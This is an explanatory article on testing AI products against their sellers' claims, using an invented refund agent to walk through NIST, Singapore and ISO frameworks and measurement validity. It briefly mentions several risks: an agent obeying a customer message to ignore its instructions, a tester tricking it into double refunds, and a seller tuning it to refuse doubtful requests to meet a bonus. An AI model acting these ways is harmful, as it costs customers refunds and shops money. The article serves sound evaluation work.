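# Testing AI products against their stated capabilities and documenting how they fail

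## What testing an AI product against its claims involves

Testing an AI product against its claims means gathering evidence, before and after release, on whether the product does what its seller says it does. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, phrased the question as "Is the AI system performing as claimed with the stated limitations?" NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) calls this claim validation. A claim here is a statement about what a product does, for whom and under what conditions, that evidence could support or contradict. "Our assistant refunds only those orders that the shop's return policy covers" is a claim in this sense, but "Our assistant delights customers" hardly qualifies.

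The running example is an invented product, a support agent that an online shop buys to handle refund requests. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and either refunds the money, refuses, or passes the case to staff. Suppose the seller claims that the agent follows the shop's return policy, but says it cannot handle orders from outside marketplaces. Testers doing a claim validation start from both statements. They send the agent requests it should be able to handle and compare its decisions with the policy. A mistake on a marketplace order would not count against the claim, because the seller disclosed that limit in advance, though a shop with many such orders might still decide not to buy the agent.

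NTIA sees two advantages in this narrow scope. It lends itself to a yes-or-no finding, and US consumer protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims. Its weakness is that the seller chooses the standard, so a seller who claims very little will pass. NTIA therefore contrasts claim validation with evaluation against criteria that don't depend on the seller's claims, such as how accurately a system does its task or whether its outputs discriminate unlawfully. Such an evaluation can also cover privacy, security and how the company governs the system. With the refund agent, an evaluator might check whether it refuses customers who write in broken English more often than others with the same entitlement, even if the seller never mentioned them. A buyer usually needs some of both kinds of testing, because a product can match its seller's claims and still be one that nobody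 should use.

### Evaluation, verification, validation and testing

People use these four words almost interchangeably, which causes confusion when a seller says it has "validated" something. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes them.

Evaluation, the broadest of them, means using a defined and documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. A shop that compares support agents from three sellers to find the best one for its needs is evaluating them.

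Verification is evaluation that aims to establish that a product meets its written specification. If the specification for the refund agent says that it must match every request to an order number before paying, the developer verifies the agent by checking that it always does. Validation is evaluation of whether the product meets the needs of its intended use, which requires knowledge of the user and the setting. The shop validates the agent by finding out whether it can settle the requests that the shop's customers send. Many of those customers will have lost their order numbers, and an agent that matches every payment to an order number, as specified, could turn them all away. It would then pass verification but fail validation.

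Testing is one of several methods of validation. NIST uses the word only for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures one or more characteristics, such as running the agent on a fixed set of refund requests and counting the correct decisions. Interviews with the shop's staff might also contribute to a validation, but they would not be tests in this sense.

NTIA's "claim validation" does not quite fit the scheme, since a claim can be true of a product that fails to meet a given shop's needs. Validation also differs from validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test result. NIST's definitions are provisional. According to its project page, last updated on July 30, 2026, the proposal was still an outline. The core meanings will probably stay the same, though, because NIST took verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international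 vocabulary of quality management, and based its definition of testing on another family of ISO standards.

### The model and the product

A model is the trained AI system that produces outputs, apart from any product built on it. Customers use a product configuration, which is one dated version of the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, safeguards and interface. The company selling the refund agent may well rent its model from a large AI laboratory. It then adds instructions, a copy of the return policy, access to the order database, permission to move money, and a chat window. Any of these can be wrong even when the model is fine; for example, the copy of the return policy might be last year's.

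Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product may inherit a model's risks, but that a finding that the model is safe does not automatically apply to the product. In one of their examples, an agent says it has issued a refund. That statement does not prove that any money moved, so a tester has to check the ledger. A grader that rewards completed refunds may also never check whether the customer controlled the account or whether the policy allowed the payment. A product's controls can also stop a model's error from doing harm. For example, a payment system that rejects any refund larger than the original price will catch some of the model's worst mistakes.

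Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to the same OpenAI model through both the programming interface that developers use (the API) and the ChatGPT website. With web search off, the website was less accurate on both benchmarks, scoring 79.1 percent to the API's 81.9 on the first and 85.9 to 88.5 on the second. With search on, accuracy fell on both the website and the API, but on the second benchmark the website did better, at 84.4 percent to the API's 80.6. These gaps are small, and on the first benchmark chance could account for them. The cited sources differed far more. Of all the web pages that the website and the API cited for a given question, only about 4 percent were cited by both. Testing the API would therefore have given a wrong picture of the citations that ChatGPT users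 see.

Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had a larger failure of the same type. In the spring of 2026, users complained that the product had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the model itself, and reported that the API was unaffected. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut long waits. On March 26, it shipped a bug that made the product discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. Anthropic's tests of the product did not catch these problems at first either. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss from the short-answer instruction, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3 percent drop on one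 of them. Testing the whole product is therefore necessary, but what testers find still depends on which test cases they choose.

Tests of a model alone are still useful. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) favours evaluating whole systems but acknowledges that if a system can search the internet during a memory test, the score no longer measures memory. Someone choosing which model to build on may prefer the cleaner comparison. Problems arise when a result for a model is used as evidence about a system, or the reverse. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) recommends that reports separate claims about models from claims about systems and, for a system, list the tools, memory, prompts and permissions behind the score, since the model's name is not enough. Sellers have a reason to confuse the two. Dave Garland, a property technology investor interviewed by Fathom in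 *The Missing Layer*, compares a seller who relies on the underlying model's reputation to one who calls a car safe because the engine is reliable, even though the steering wheel is faulty.

### Why buyers cannot simply look

A shop can try the refund agent for a week before buying it, but in that time it cannot see the rare, expensive mistakes or how the agent handles the January returns. The seller knows more because it has logs from other customers.

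In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can collapse when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. In his example, good and bad used cars sell for the same price, so owners of good cars keep them. Average quality drops, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too. In his numerical version, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each unit of quality at one and a half times what sellers do. At a price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, which is worth only 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price, although both sides would have gained from trading.

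In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built an experimental market of this kind, in which participants could delegate decisions to AI systems of mixed quality. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. An accuracy score helped them avoid the bad ones. The analogy with cars is imperfect because Akerlof's seller knows the car, while the seller of an AI product may not know how good it is in a particular shop. The laboratory that supplied the model knows even less about what happens there. NIST describes the same split, with technical insight at one end of the supply chain and knowledge of how the product is used at the other. A good test therefore often produces knowledge that neither side had.

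When buyers cannot inspect a product's quality before relying on it, they need credible tests, records of past failures, and remedies when something goes wrong. Airline passengers rely on these instead of inspecting the engines themselves. *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the term "trust infrastructure" for such arrangements in AI and points to American aviation, which has independent crash investigations and a protected channel for reporting near misses. Nguyen remarks that most organizations buying frontier AI know less about how the models behave than about where their office furniture comes from. The essay also argues that countries and companies with trust infrastructure will win markets, but this claim rests mostly on historical parallels. The basic case for tests, records and remedies does not depend on those parallels.

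A test would show the shop how often the refund agent decides correctly, and a record would list the requests it is known to get wrong. A remedy settles who pays for its errors. Remedies also make the tests more believable, because sellers who overstate what their products can do have to pay for it. Akerlof mentions guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller, and Garland asks AI companies whether they would underwrite the risk themselves. European law is moving in that direction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability, under which an injured person need not prove negligence, to software and AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to *Software, digital products and AI* by the law firm Wolf Theiss.

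NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) says that companies that release AI systems should have to produce the evidence for as long as those systems are in use. One way to do this is independent certification, in which an outside body states that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for every AI system, and it noted the concern that compulsory certification would protect large incumbents from new competitors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) records outside assessors' complaint that the companies they assess often will not give them the information they need.

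### Why AI products are harder to test than ordinary software

An AI product may handle a refund request correctly today and get the same request wrong tomorrow, even if nobody changes the code, whereas a conventional refund form will normally keep working for the same order until somebody changes its code. When Encarnación and colleagues asked each question three times under identical conditions, the answers disagreed on 6 to 21 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, the route and whether search was on. One correct refund decision is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct, even for the same message.

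The form also has only a few fields, so a tester can test most of what people might enter, but the agent accepts anything a customer can type, including a plea for sympathy, two orders in one message, or an instruction to ignore the return policy. NIST describes a combinatorial explosion of situations that an evaluator might want to cover with limited time and money. Those situations also change over time. *From More to Better* (2026) points out that people change how they use a product even when their tasks stay similar: some get better at prompting it, and others leave after a bad first experience and never see the improved version.

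The parts of a product can also change separately. The shop may revise its policy, the seller may edit the instructions, and the laboratory may replace the model, each without telling the others. Claude Code went through its three damaging changes in about six weeks. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested and can become outdated at any time.

According to NIST, formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is generally out of reach for large models, and evaluators will often have to settle for tendencies and likelihoods. They therefore often can't give the yes-or-no answer that makes claim validation attractive. "The agent follows the return policy" has to become something like "the agent follows the return policy in at least this share of requests of this kind", and the share is meaningful only if the tested requests resemble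 real ones closely enough. Even a product that passes every test may fail in cases the tests did not cover.

Testing AI products shares some problems with testing large conventional systems, which are also complex and which nobody tests exhaustively. *From More to Better* reports that its contributors agreed AI products pose unusual difficulties but disagreed on whether these call for new methods, since older tools, such as releasing a change to a few users first, still catch unexpected failures.

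Testing starts with choosing a framework (NIST alone offers several) and writing the claim so that a test could contradict it. Testers then build the cases, run them on one dated configuration, and work out how much the result proves. They record the failures and known limitations next to the score, where a buyer will find them. After release, someone has to monitor the live product and retest it when anything the claim depends on changes.

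## Choosing a testing framework

A testing framework is a published method for deciding what to test, running the tests and reporting the results. Without one, the shop could still send the refund agent a few hundred old requests and count the mistakes, but somebody would have to decide which requests to send, whether a needless handover to staff counts as a mistake, and how many mistakes are too many. A framework prompts the shop to decide these things beforehand, because if it decides them after seeing the results, it can easily make choices that let the agent pass.

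None of the main frameworks gives the shop a pass mark for its agent, though. They provide steps to follow, lists of risks and sometimes software, but the organization has to decide how good is good enough. The frameworks differ in what they are meant to test and how much work they leave to the tester.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

The newest is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which NIST released as a first public draft on August 7, 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, calls for a TEVV methodology, and AI 200-2 is a way to design one. NIST intends it for systems ranging from simple statistical models to agents.

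An organization that follows the method ends up with a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment built for its own purposes. Testers use a set of Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the "measurement concepts of interest". The scheme is easier to follow in reverse, starting with a concept the shop cares about, such as whether the agent follows the return policy. That is too broad to measure directly, so the shop might divide it into two Blocks, one for refunds the agent wrongly granted and one for refunds it wrongly refused. To get data on each, the shop might use an Event, such as an afternoon on which staff pose as customers, and a Tool, such as a program that compares the agent's decisions with the payment ledger. The same afternoon could supply data on both Blocks.

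Working from the concept to the data guards against the common mistake of measuring whatever the available software measures. If the shop already had a program that scores politeness, it might be tempted to report its scores. Under this scheme, it would first have to name a concept for which politeness is evidence.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Larry Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages. NIST illustrates them in its draft with an example TEVV-Athlon, and they can also be applied to the refund agent.

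In the "articulate and organize" stage, the organization sets out its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent can pay refunds without staff approving each one. Its main concern would then be wrongful payments. If the shop only wanted the agent to draft replies for staff to send, wrongful payments would matter much less, and the shop might care more about whether the drafts save time.

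In the next stage, "define and construct", the shop decides what to measure and builds the means of measuring it. It would choose its Blocks, write the script for the staff who pose as customers, and set up the comparison with the ledger. It would also be sensible to write down the pass mark at this stage.

In "Apply and measure," the shop runs the test by putting one dated configuration of the agent through the Events and keeping the data.

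In the last stage, "synthesize and interrogate", the shop interprets the results to make a decision. It might find that the agent seldom pays out wrongly, but that most of its wrongful payments involve orders with several items. It could then let the agent refund single-item orders alone and send the rest to staff. It should also question the test. Staff who know the return policy by heart probably don't write like customers who have never read it, so the test was probably easier for the agent than real use will be.

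Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, thinks this last stage may be the most important for people in that field. Before relying on any result, Marks would want to know what the organization was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test. A buyer who runs no tests can ask a seller the same questions. If the seller of the refund agent presents an impressive report, the shop can ask whether any test customers had lost their order numbers.

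Organizations can use the stages before release or on a live product, since NIST says they can apply the framework as needed. But the framework leaves nearly everything specific to the tester, including the choice of concepts, the test cases and the pass mark. An organization that has misjudged its own risks can complete all four stages properly and still produce a report on the wrong ones. There is also no track record yet to show whether organizations that use the method make better decisions than those with an ordinary test plan.

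### NIST's practices for benchmark evaluations

NIST's other draft, AI 800-2, is narrower. It deals with automated benchmark evaluations, in which a program gives an AI system a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the practices reflect the center's experience of testing frontier models with American AI companies. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but NIST expects better reports to help people who buy AI products too.

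The draft has a glossary and three sections, which follow the order of the work. The first section covers defining the evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, which is harder than it sounds. In a separate discussion of open problems in measurement, NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a benchmark measuring accuracy at answering maths problems. NIST also lists as an open question how evaluators should pick the right target and metric for a given goal. The shop would face this difficulty at once, because public benchmarks for customer service agents do not use its return policies, and an agent that applies an invented policy well may still misread a real one.

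The middle section covers implementing and running the evaluation. An agent needs something to act on as well as questions to answer, so the shop would have to give it a copy of the order database and a payment system that moves no real money. How the shop sets these up could change the score. For instance, if the test database has no duplicate orders, the agent can't fail by refunding the same purchase twice.

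The final section of AI 800-2 covers analysing and reporting the results. It may be the most useful part for a buyer, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator got it. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics.

NIST says that benchmark evaluations cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organizations that are short of time, expertise or resources. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of agents argued that accuracy alone is not enough. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it.

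The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include institutes in the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya, has since produced a similar guide, NAAIMES (2026). The network completed it in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide also concerns automated evaluations, but it omits much that the shop would need. It does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, adversarial testing or the evaluation of agents. For problems specific to agents, such as setting up the isolated environment in which they run, it refers readers to AI 800-2 among other works.

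### Whether the NIST drafts are final

NIST does not appear to have finalized either draft. Comments on AI 800-2 closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST's list of updates from early December 2026 includes no final version, though the list is incomplete. Comments on AI 200-2 closed only on October 6. On November 24, NIST released another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI in general.) NIST has also published AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), on monitoring AI systems after release.

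A shop has little reason to wait for the final versions, because following them is voluntary either way. But it should record which draft it used, since the wording may change.

### Singapore's AI Verify and its assurance pilot

Singapore began earlier and has tried more of its approach on real products. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary testing framework with free software. It covers eleven principles, including fairness, robustness, transparency and human oversight. The company runs technical tests for some of these. A robustness test, for example, might measure how far a model's accuracy falls when someone corrupts its inputs. For principles that don't suit technical tests, the company answers process checks and supplies documents as evidence. To show human oversight, the shop might produce its written rule for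 when staff must take over from the agent. Some process checks cover what happens after release, such as who is responsible when something goes wrong.

IMDA sets no ethical standard for systems to meet. A company that completes the process gets a report on its system, but no guarantee that the system is free of risk or bias. The original software was for conventional models that classify things or predict numbers, so it could not have tested a conversational refund agent. IMDA has since extended the framework to generative AI, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up in 2023, offers Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models.

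The starter kit for testing applications built on large language models, which IMDA released for public consultation in May 2025, is more useful to the shop. It is a voluntary guide to testing the finished application. The consultation draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and vulnerability to prompts written to subvert the application. All four apply to the refund agent, which could invent a clause of the return policy, insult a customer, reveal another customer's address, or obey a message telling it to ignore its instructions. A shop that had never bought an AI product might have thought of only the first two. The list doesn't cover every failure, such as refunding the wrong item.

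IMDA and the foundation had meanwhile run the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 to find out what happens when companies try to test such applications. They matched 17 organizations that had deployed generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot focused on whether whole applications worked reliably in actual use, so the organizers did not prescribe a common set of tests. Each organization and its tester decided which risks mattered for that application and how to test for them.

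The organizers drew four lessons from this. The most basic was that the setting determines which risks are worth testing. They also found that hardly anyone had suitable test data, so testers had to create realistic and difficult cases, using both people and AI. The shop has years of old refund requests, but these may not be suitable either, because customers wrote them to human staff and may write differently to a machine, especially if they think they can trick it.

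Another lesson was to check the application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the agent looked up the wrong order or misread the policy, and the two faults need different fixes. The last lesson was that testers needed language models to score large numbers of outputs, but had to check those scores against human judgement.

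These lessons are reflections from people who volunteered for the pilot, and nobody tested the same applications with another method for comparison. They are still better evidence about using a framework than anything available for the TEVV-Athlon, because they come from real applications and the ordinary difficulties paid testers had. They also fit NIST's decision to start with objectives. In July 2025, IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

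### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series of documents on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. By the end of 2025 they had published part 2, an overview of testing AI systems. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet mature enough for a full international standard. Other parts were still in preparation, including ones on verification and validation analysis, red teaming (testing in which people play the attacker), and assessing the quality of systems that generate text from prompts.

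Part 2 covers how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing family of software testing standards, to AI systems. The family covers the management of testing as well as the tests. Testers identify the risks, write a plan that deals with them, choose techniques, run the tests and document each step. For the refund agent, a tester would record the risk of double refunds, the cases that tested for it and the results. The standard does not specify how many double refunds are acceptable.

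NIST's proposed testing standard is still only an outline. It would provide an overarching framework without prescribing methods, and NIST wants it to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. NIST hopes an American committee will propose the finished draft to the ISO/IEC committee on AI. After that, NIST does not expect to maintain the document and would have no more say over the result than any other contributor. A final standard is therefore probably a long way off.

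### Comparing the frameworks

| Framework | Object tested | Stage | Who sets the pass mark | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Any AI system in its intended use | Before or after release | The organization | A custom assessment, interpreted for a decision | None; voluntary draft |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Language models and agents, through automated benchmarks | Mostly before release; repeatable later | The evaluator or the buyer | Scores with an account of how they arose | None; voluntary draft |
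| AI Verify | An AI system and the company's processes around it | Before release, with checks on later oversight | The company | A report of test results and process checks | None; voluntary |
| Singapore's starter kit | A finished application built on a language model | Mostly before release | The company | Test results on common risks | None; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | AI systems in general | Throughout development and use | The organization, in its test plan | Documented plans, cases and results | None by itself; a contract or law can require it |

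A shop can make any of these frameworks binding on a seller by writing it into the contract, so the last column matters less than it may seem to. But a seller could honour a promise to "follow AI 200-2" with a very poor test, because whoever designs the assessment decides so much of its content. A better clause would name the test cases, the pass mark and the configuration.

The TEVV-Athlon is the best starting point for the refund agent. The shop needs to decide whether this agent, with access to its orders and money, can work without staff approval, so the test should cover the whole product in its intended use. The starter kit is a good supplement because it helps the shop remember risks that don't come up in ordinary refund requests. AI 800-2 can help the shop or the seller run and report the automated part of the test properly. A small shop could write a page of objectives, spend one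 afternoon on role play, and ask the seller for the rest.

AI Verify's process checks would suit a larger retailer that has to show its board or a regulator how it governs several AI systems. The ISO/IEC series best suits the seller, particularly if it already follows the 29119 standards for its other software or has big customers who ask for documents in that format. A shop that bought the agent for a trial of a few months could get most of the same benefits more cheaply.

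### The problem of comparing results

These frameworks let each organization design its own assessment, which makes them adaptable but also makes their results hard to compare. Suppose two sellers of refund agents each carry out a careful TEVV-Athlon. One tests with polite requests written by its own staff, and the other with the angriest messages from last January. The second seller reports a lower score, but the shop can't tell from the two reports which agent is better. A regulator would find it even harder to compare fifty such reports. AI companies already publish results in incompatible formats, often without the details readers need to compare them, and these frameworks could add to the confusion.

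Marks accepts that the pressure for a more uniform framework is reasonable, since auditors want evidence and executives want results they can understand. But Marks thinks standardizing the framework would destroy its value. An organization can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment, even if it didn't assess the right risk. A measure can also stop being a good measure when it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law, which NIST discusses in the draft. If every refund agent had to pass the same public test, sellers would train their agents for that test.

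The other reply is that AI uses differ too much for fixed tests to be informative. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* makes the general point that the right way to measure a component can change with the context in which the system operates. A wrongful refund costs a shop money, while the corresponding error at the hospital in Singapore's pilot could injure a patient, so no single pass mark would make sense for both. In its comment on the proposed testing standard, TechNet (2025), an association whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's plan for an overarching framework. Developers have an interest in a framework without fixed tests because their products cannot fail it.

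Software testers had a similar argument in 2014, when many of them signed a petition against the 29119 standards, on which ISO and IEC are now building their AI series. The petitioners denied that the standards represented a consensus of their profession. Many also believed that good testing depends on judgement in context, and that a standard process and its paperwork tend to displace that judgement.

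NIST seems to have concluded that both kinds of test are necessary. In July 2026, a few weeks before it released the TEVV-Athlon draft, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme in which it grades models itself on data hidden from their developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with large vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. NIST tests every model on the same hidden data, so the scores are comparable and developers can't simply train on the answers. Kelley's (2026) *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* notes that the grading covers only selected areas. The scores are also for models, not finished products, so they would help the refund agent's seller more than the shop.

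The objection holds for sellers' reports, but the shop can avoid much of the problem by designing one assessment for its own needs. It can run both agents through it with the same requests, copy of the order database and rule for what counts as a mistake. The results will mean little to a furniture dealer with a different policy, but the shop will know which agent handled its own refunds better. A regulator can't do this, because it has to compare products that different companies tested for different purposes. It could at least require every report to state the configuration, the source of the test cases and the pass mark, so that it can see which results it should not compare.

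## Writing a claim that a test can check

Suppose the seller of the refund agent advertises that it "handles refunds with 95% accuracy". The claim doesn't define accuracy, so two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same agent, for instance if only one counts a needless handover to staff as a failure. The figure may also be unimpressive, because if 19 out of 20 customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one, an agent that pays everyone who asks is 95% accurate.

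Before testing, the shop has to turn the advertisement into a claim that names the product, the requests and the results it covers.

### What the seller claims and what it tested

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for judging whether a test result supports a claim about an AI system. Four of the same researchers wrote a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), which reduces the method to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

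Testers first decide whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something they can measure directly, such as how often a model gets arithmetic right. A construct is abstract, like intelligence, and testers can only infer it from things they can measure. In the brief's example, good arithmetic scores may show that a model can serve as a calculator, but they are poor evidence that it is intelligent. For the refund agent, "pays the amount that the return policy prescribes" is a criterion because the shop can check the ledger against the policy, while "understands your customers" is a construct.

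The seller may have measured something other than what it claims, such as the underlying model's score on a public benchmark. The more the claim differs from what the seller measured, the more evidence the seller needs to support it. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, which also involves common sense and adaptability.

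A test that doesn't match the claim may still support a narrower one. If the seller claims that the agent understands customers but tested whether it finds the right order from a vague description, the result is weak evidence for that claim. The shop may still find it useful to know that the agent finds orders.

Sometimes the shop does care about a construct, such as whether the agent treats customers fairly, that it can't read directly from its records. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe four levels from a vague idea to a measurement, and say AI researchers tend to skip the second. The shop would start with the background concept, fairness. It would then choose a precise meaning, for instance that customers with the same entitlement get the same decision however well they write English. Next it would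 build an instrument, such as pairs of requests with identical facts, one in fluent English and one in broken English. The agent's decisions on those pairs would be the measurements. Writing down the precise meaning lets the shop and the seller discuss what fairness is before they argue about the score.

### Five types of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues take their account of a good match from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests. They quote Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same set of refund requests can therefore be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five types of validity.

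Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the cases included in the claim. If all the test requests concern single-item orders, the test leaves out partial refunds, so the seller cannot use it to support a claim about refunds in general.

A result has criterion validity if it agrees with an accepted standard or predicts one. The seller might use audits of the ledger to show that agents with higher scores on its own test later made fewer wrongful payments. Criterion validity matters most when the claim concerns a different criterion from the one the test measures.

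A test has construct validity if it measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure. Suppose a seller reports a "customer understanding" score assigned by an automated grader. The score should rise and fall with other evidence of understanding, such as customers' own ratings, and not merely with the length of the replies. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. For example, two graders that both rely on an outdated return policy will agree on wrong scores.

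External validity is whether a test result holds in other settings. An agent that does well when staff type careful test messages in October may do worse in January, when impatient customers write from their phones.

Consequential validity is about what happens when people act on the result. If the shop pays the seller a bonus for a low rate of wrongful payments, the seller may tune the agent to refuse every doubtful request, including those from honest customers.

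Testers don't have to work equally hard on all five types of validity. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, content and external validity always need attention, but criterion and construct validity need no separate work when testers measure the very thing the claim is about. This is a strong practical reason to write claims about criteria. Their example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, so GPQA scores are fairly good evidence of how well a model answers questions of that kind. A claim about general reasoning would need support from all five types of validity. GPQA's creators had not compared its scores with other tests of reasoning, and it was unclear how far the questions tested reasoning instead of memorized knowledge.

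Psychologists disagree about whether to keep the types of validity separate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that Samuel Messick merged them into a single concept, construct validity, in 1989. Salaudeen and colleagues side with later critics who thought the merger undervalued practical usefulness. The critics seem right where buyers are concerned, because a test that reliably predicts wrongful payments is worth having even if nobody can say what ability it measures.

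Evaluators also can't always assess all five types of validity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied the framework to properties such as situational awareness but left out criterion validity because there was no accepted standard for comparison. The shop can assess criterion validity because it has a ledger to compare against.

### Different claims need different evidence

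The shop also has to know what kind of claim it is making. Palia and colleagues warn against letting a number collected for one purpose come to be used for another.

One verified case shows that a failure is possible. If a tester persuades the agent to refund the same order twice, and the ledger confirms both payments, the shop can demand a fix without knowing how often this happens. The finding holds for the conditions in which the tester observed it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that such evidence alone doesn't justify a claim about how common the behaviour is in real use.

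To claim that a failure occurs at a given rate, the shop needs a defined population of requests, a fair way to sample from it, and counts of both the sampled requests and the failures. It also has to allow for requests that are not independent, such as twenty messages from the same customer.

Finding many failures is no substitute for testing a stated claim, because people who look for failures choose requests that seem likely to cause them. If a skilled tester makes an agent fail with half of her messages, that rate partly reflects her skill, and a less skilled tester would get a lower rate from the same agent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate of harm therefore depends on the model and also on how testers provoke the harm, how they score it, what attacker they imagine and how they sample.

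A tester who spends the week on elaborate tricks may never notice that the agent mishandles ordinary exchanges. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users, using two measures of text similarity. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers write, but they can't show how often ordinary users will run into trouble.

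A claim that version A beats version B requires testing both under the same conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary clinical trial to explain this. In the trial, 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. These figures describe the trial. The claim that patients in general would survive longer is an inference, and the claim that the treatment is better is a judgement that also depends on side effects and perhaps cost. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would have been invalid however many patients took part. A seller makes the same mistake if it gives the new version of its agent three attempts at each request and the old version only one.

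A claim that a safeguard works is also a comparison, so the shop should send the same difficult requests with the safeguard off and then on. If the agent never tries to pay twice with the safeguard off, a clean result with it on doesn't show that the safeguard works. Kaur similarly recommends trying the test on a system known to have the fault. Unless testers know how often their method finds the fault there, they can't interpret a failure to find it elsewhere.

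The hardest claim to support is that a failure is absent. A clean test, one in which the failure never appears, can put an upper limit on how often it occurs among requests like those tested, and the limit depends on the number of requests. The test puts no limit on the rate in live use unless there is reason to think that live requests resemble those tested. The agent might fail on a type of request that the testers rarely sent but customers send often. Kaur still considers clean results useful, since a clean run of several hundred prompts is substantial evidence that the failure occurs in fewer than one in a hundred responses.

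A seller should promise that a failure is rarer than some stated rate, not that it will never happen. When the shop needs "never", it may do better to make the claim about a conventional control, such as a payment system that rejects a second refund on the same item. Engineers have a much better chance of verifying that claim than a similar one about a language model.

### From the model's score to the customer's money

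Sellers often support their claims with a chain of reasoning. For example, a seller might argue that an agent will propose the right refunds because the model it is built on scores well on a benchmark, and that few customers will lose money because staff will review the proposals and catch most of the remaining errors. A tester could measure four different things in this chain: the model's answers, the agent's proposals, the decisions after review, and the consequences for customers and the shop.

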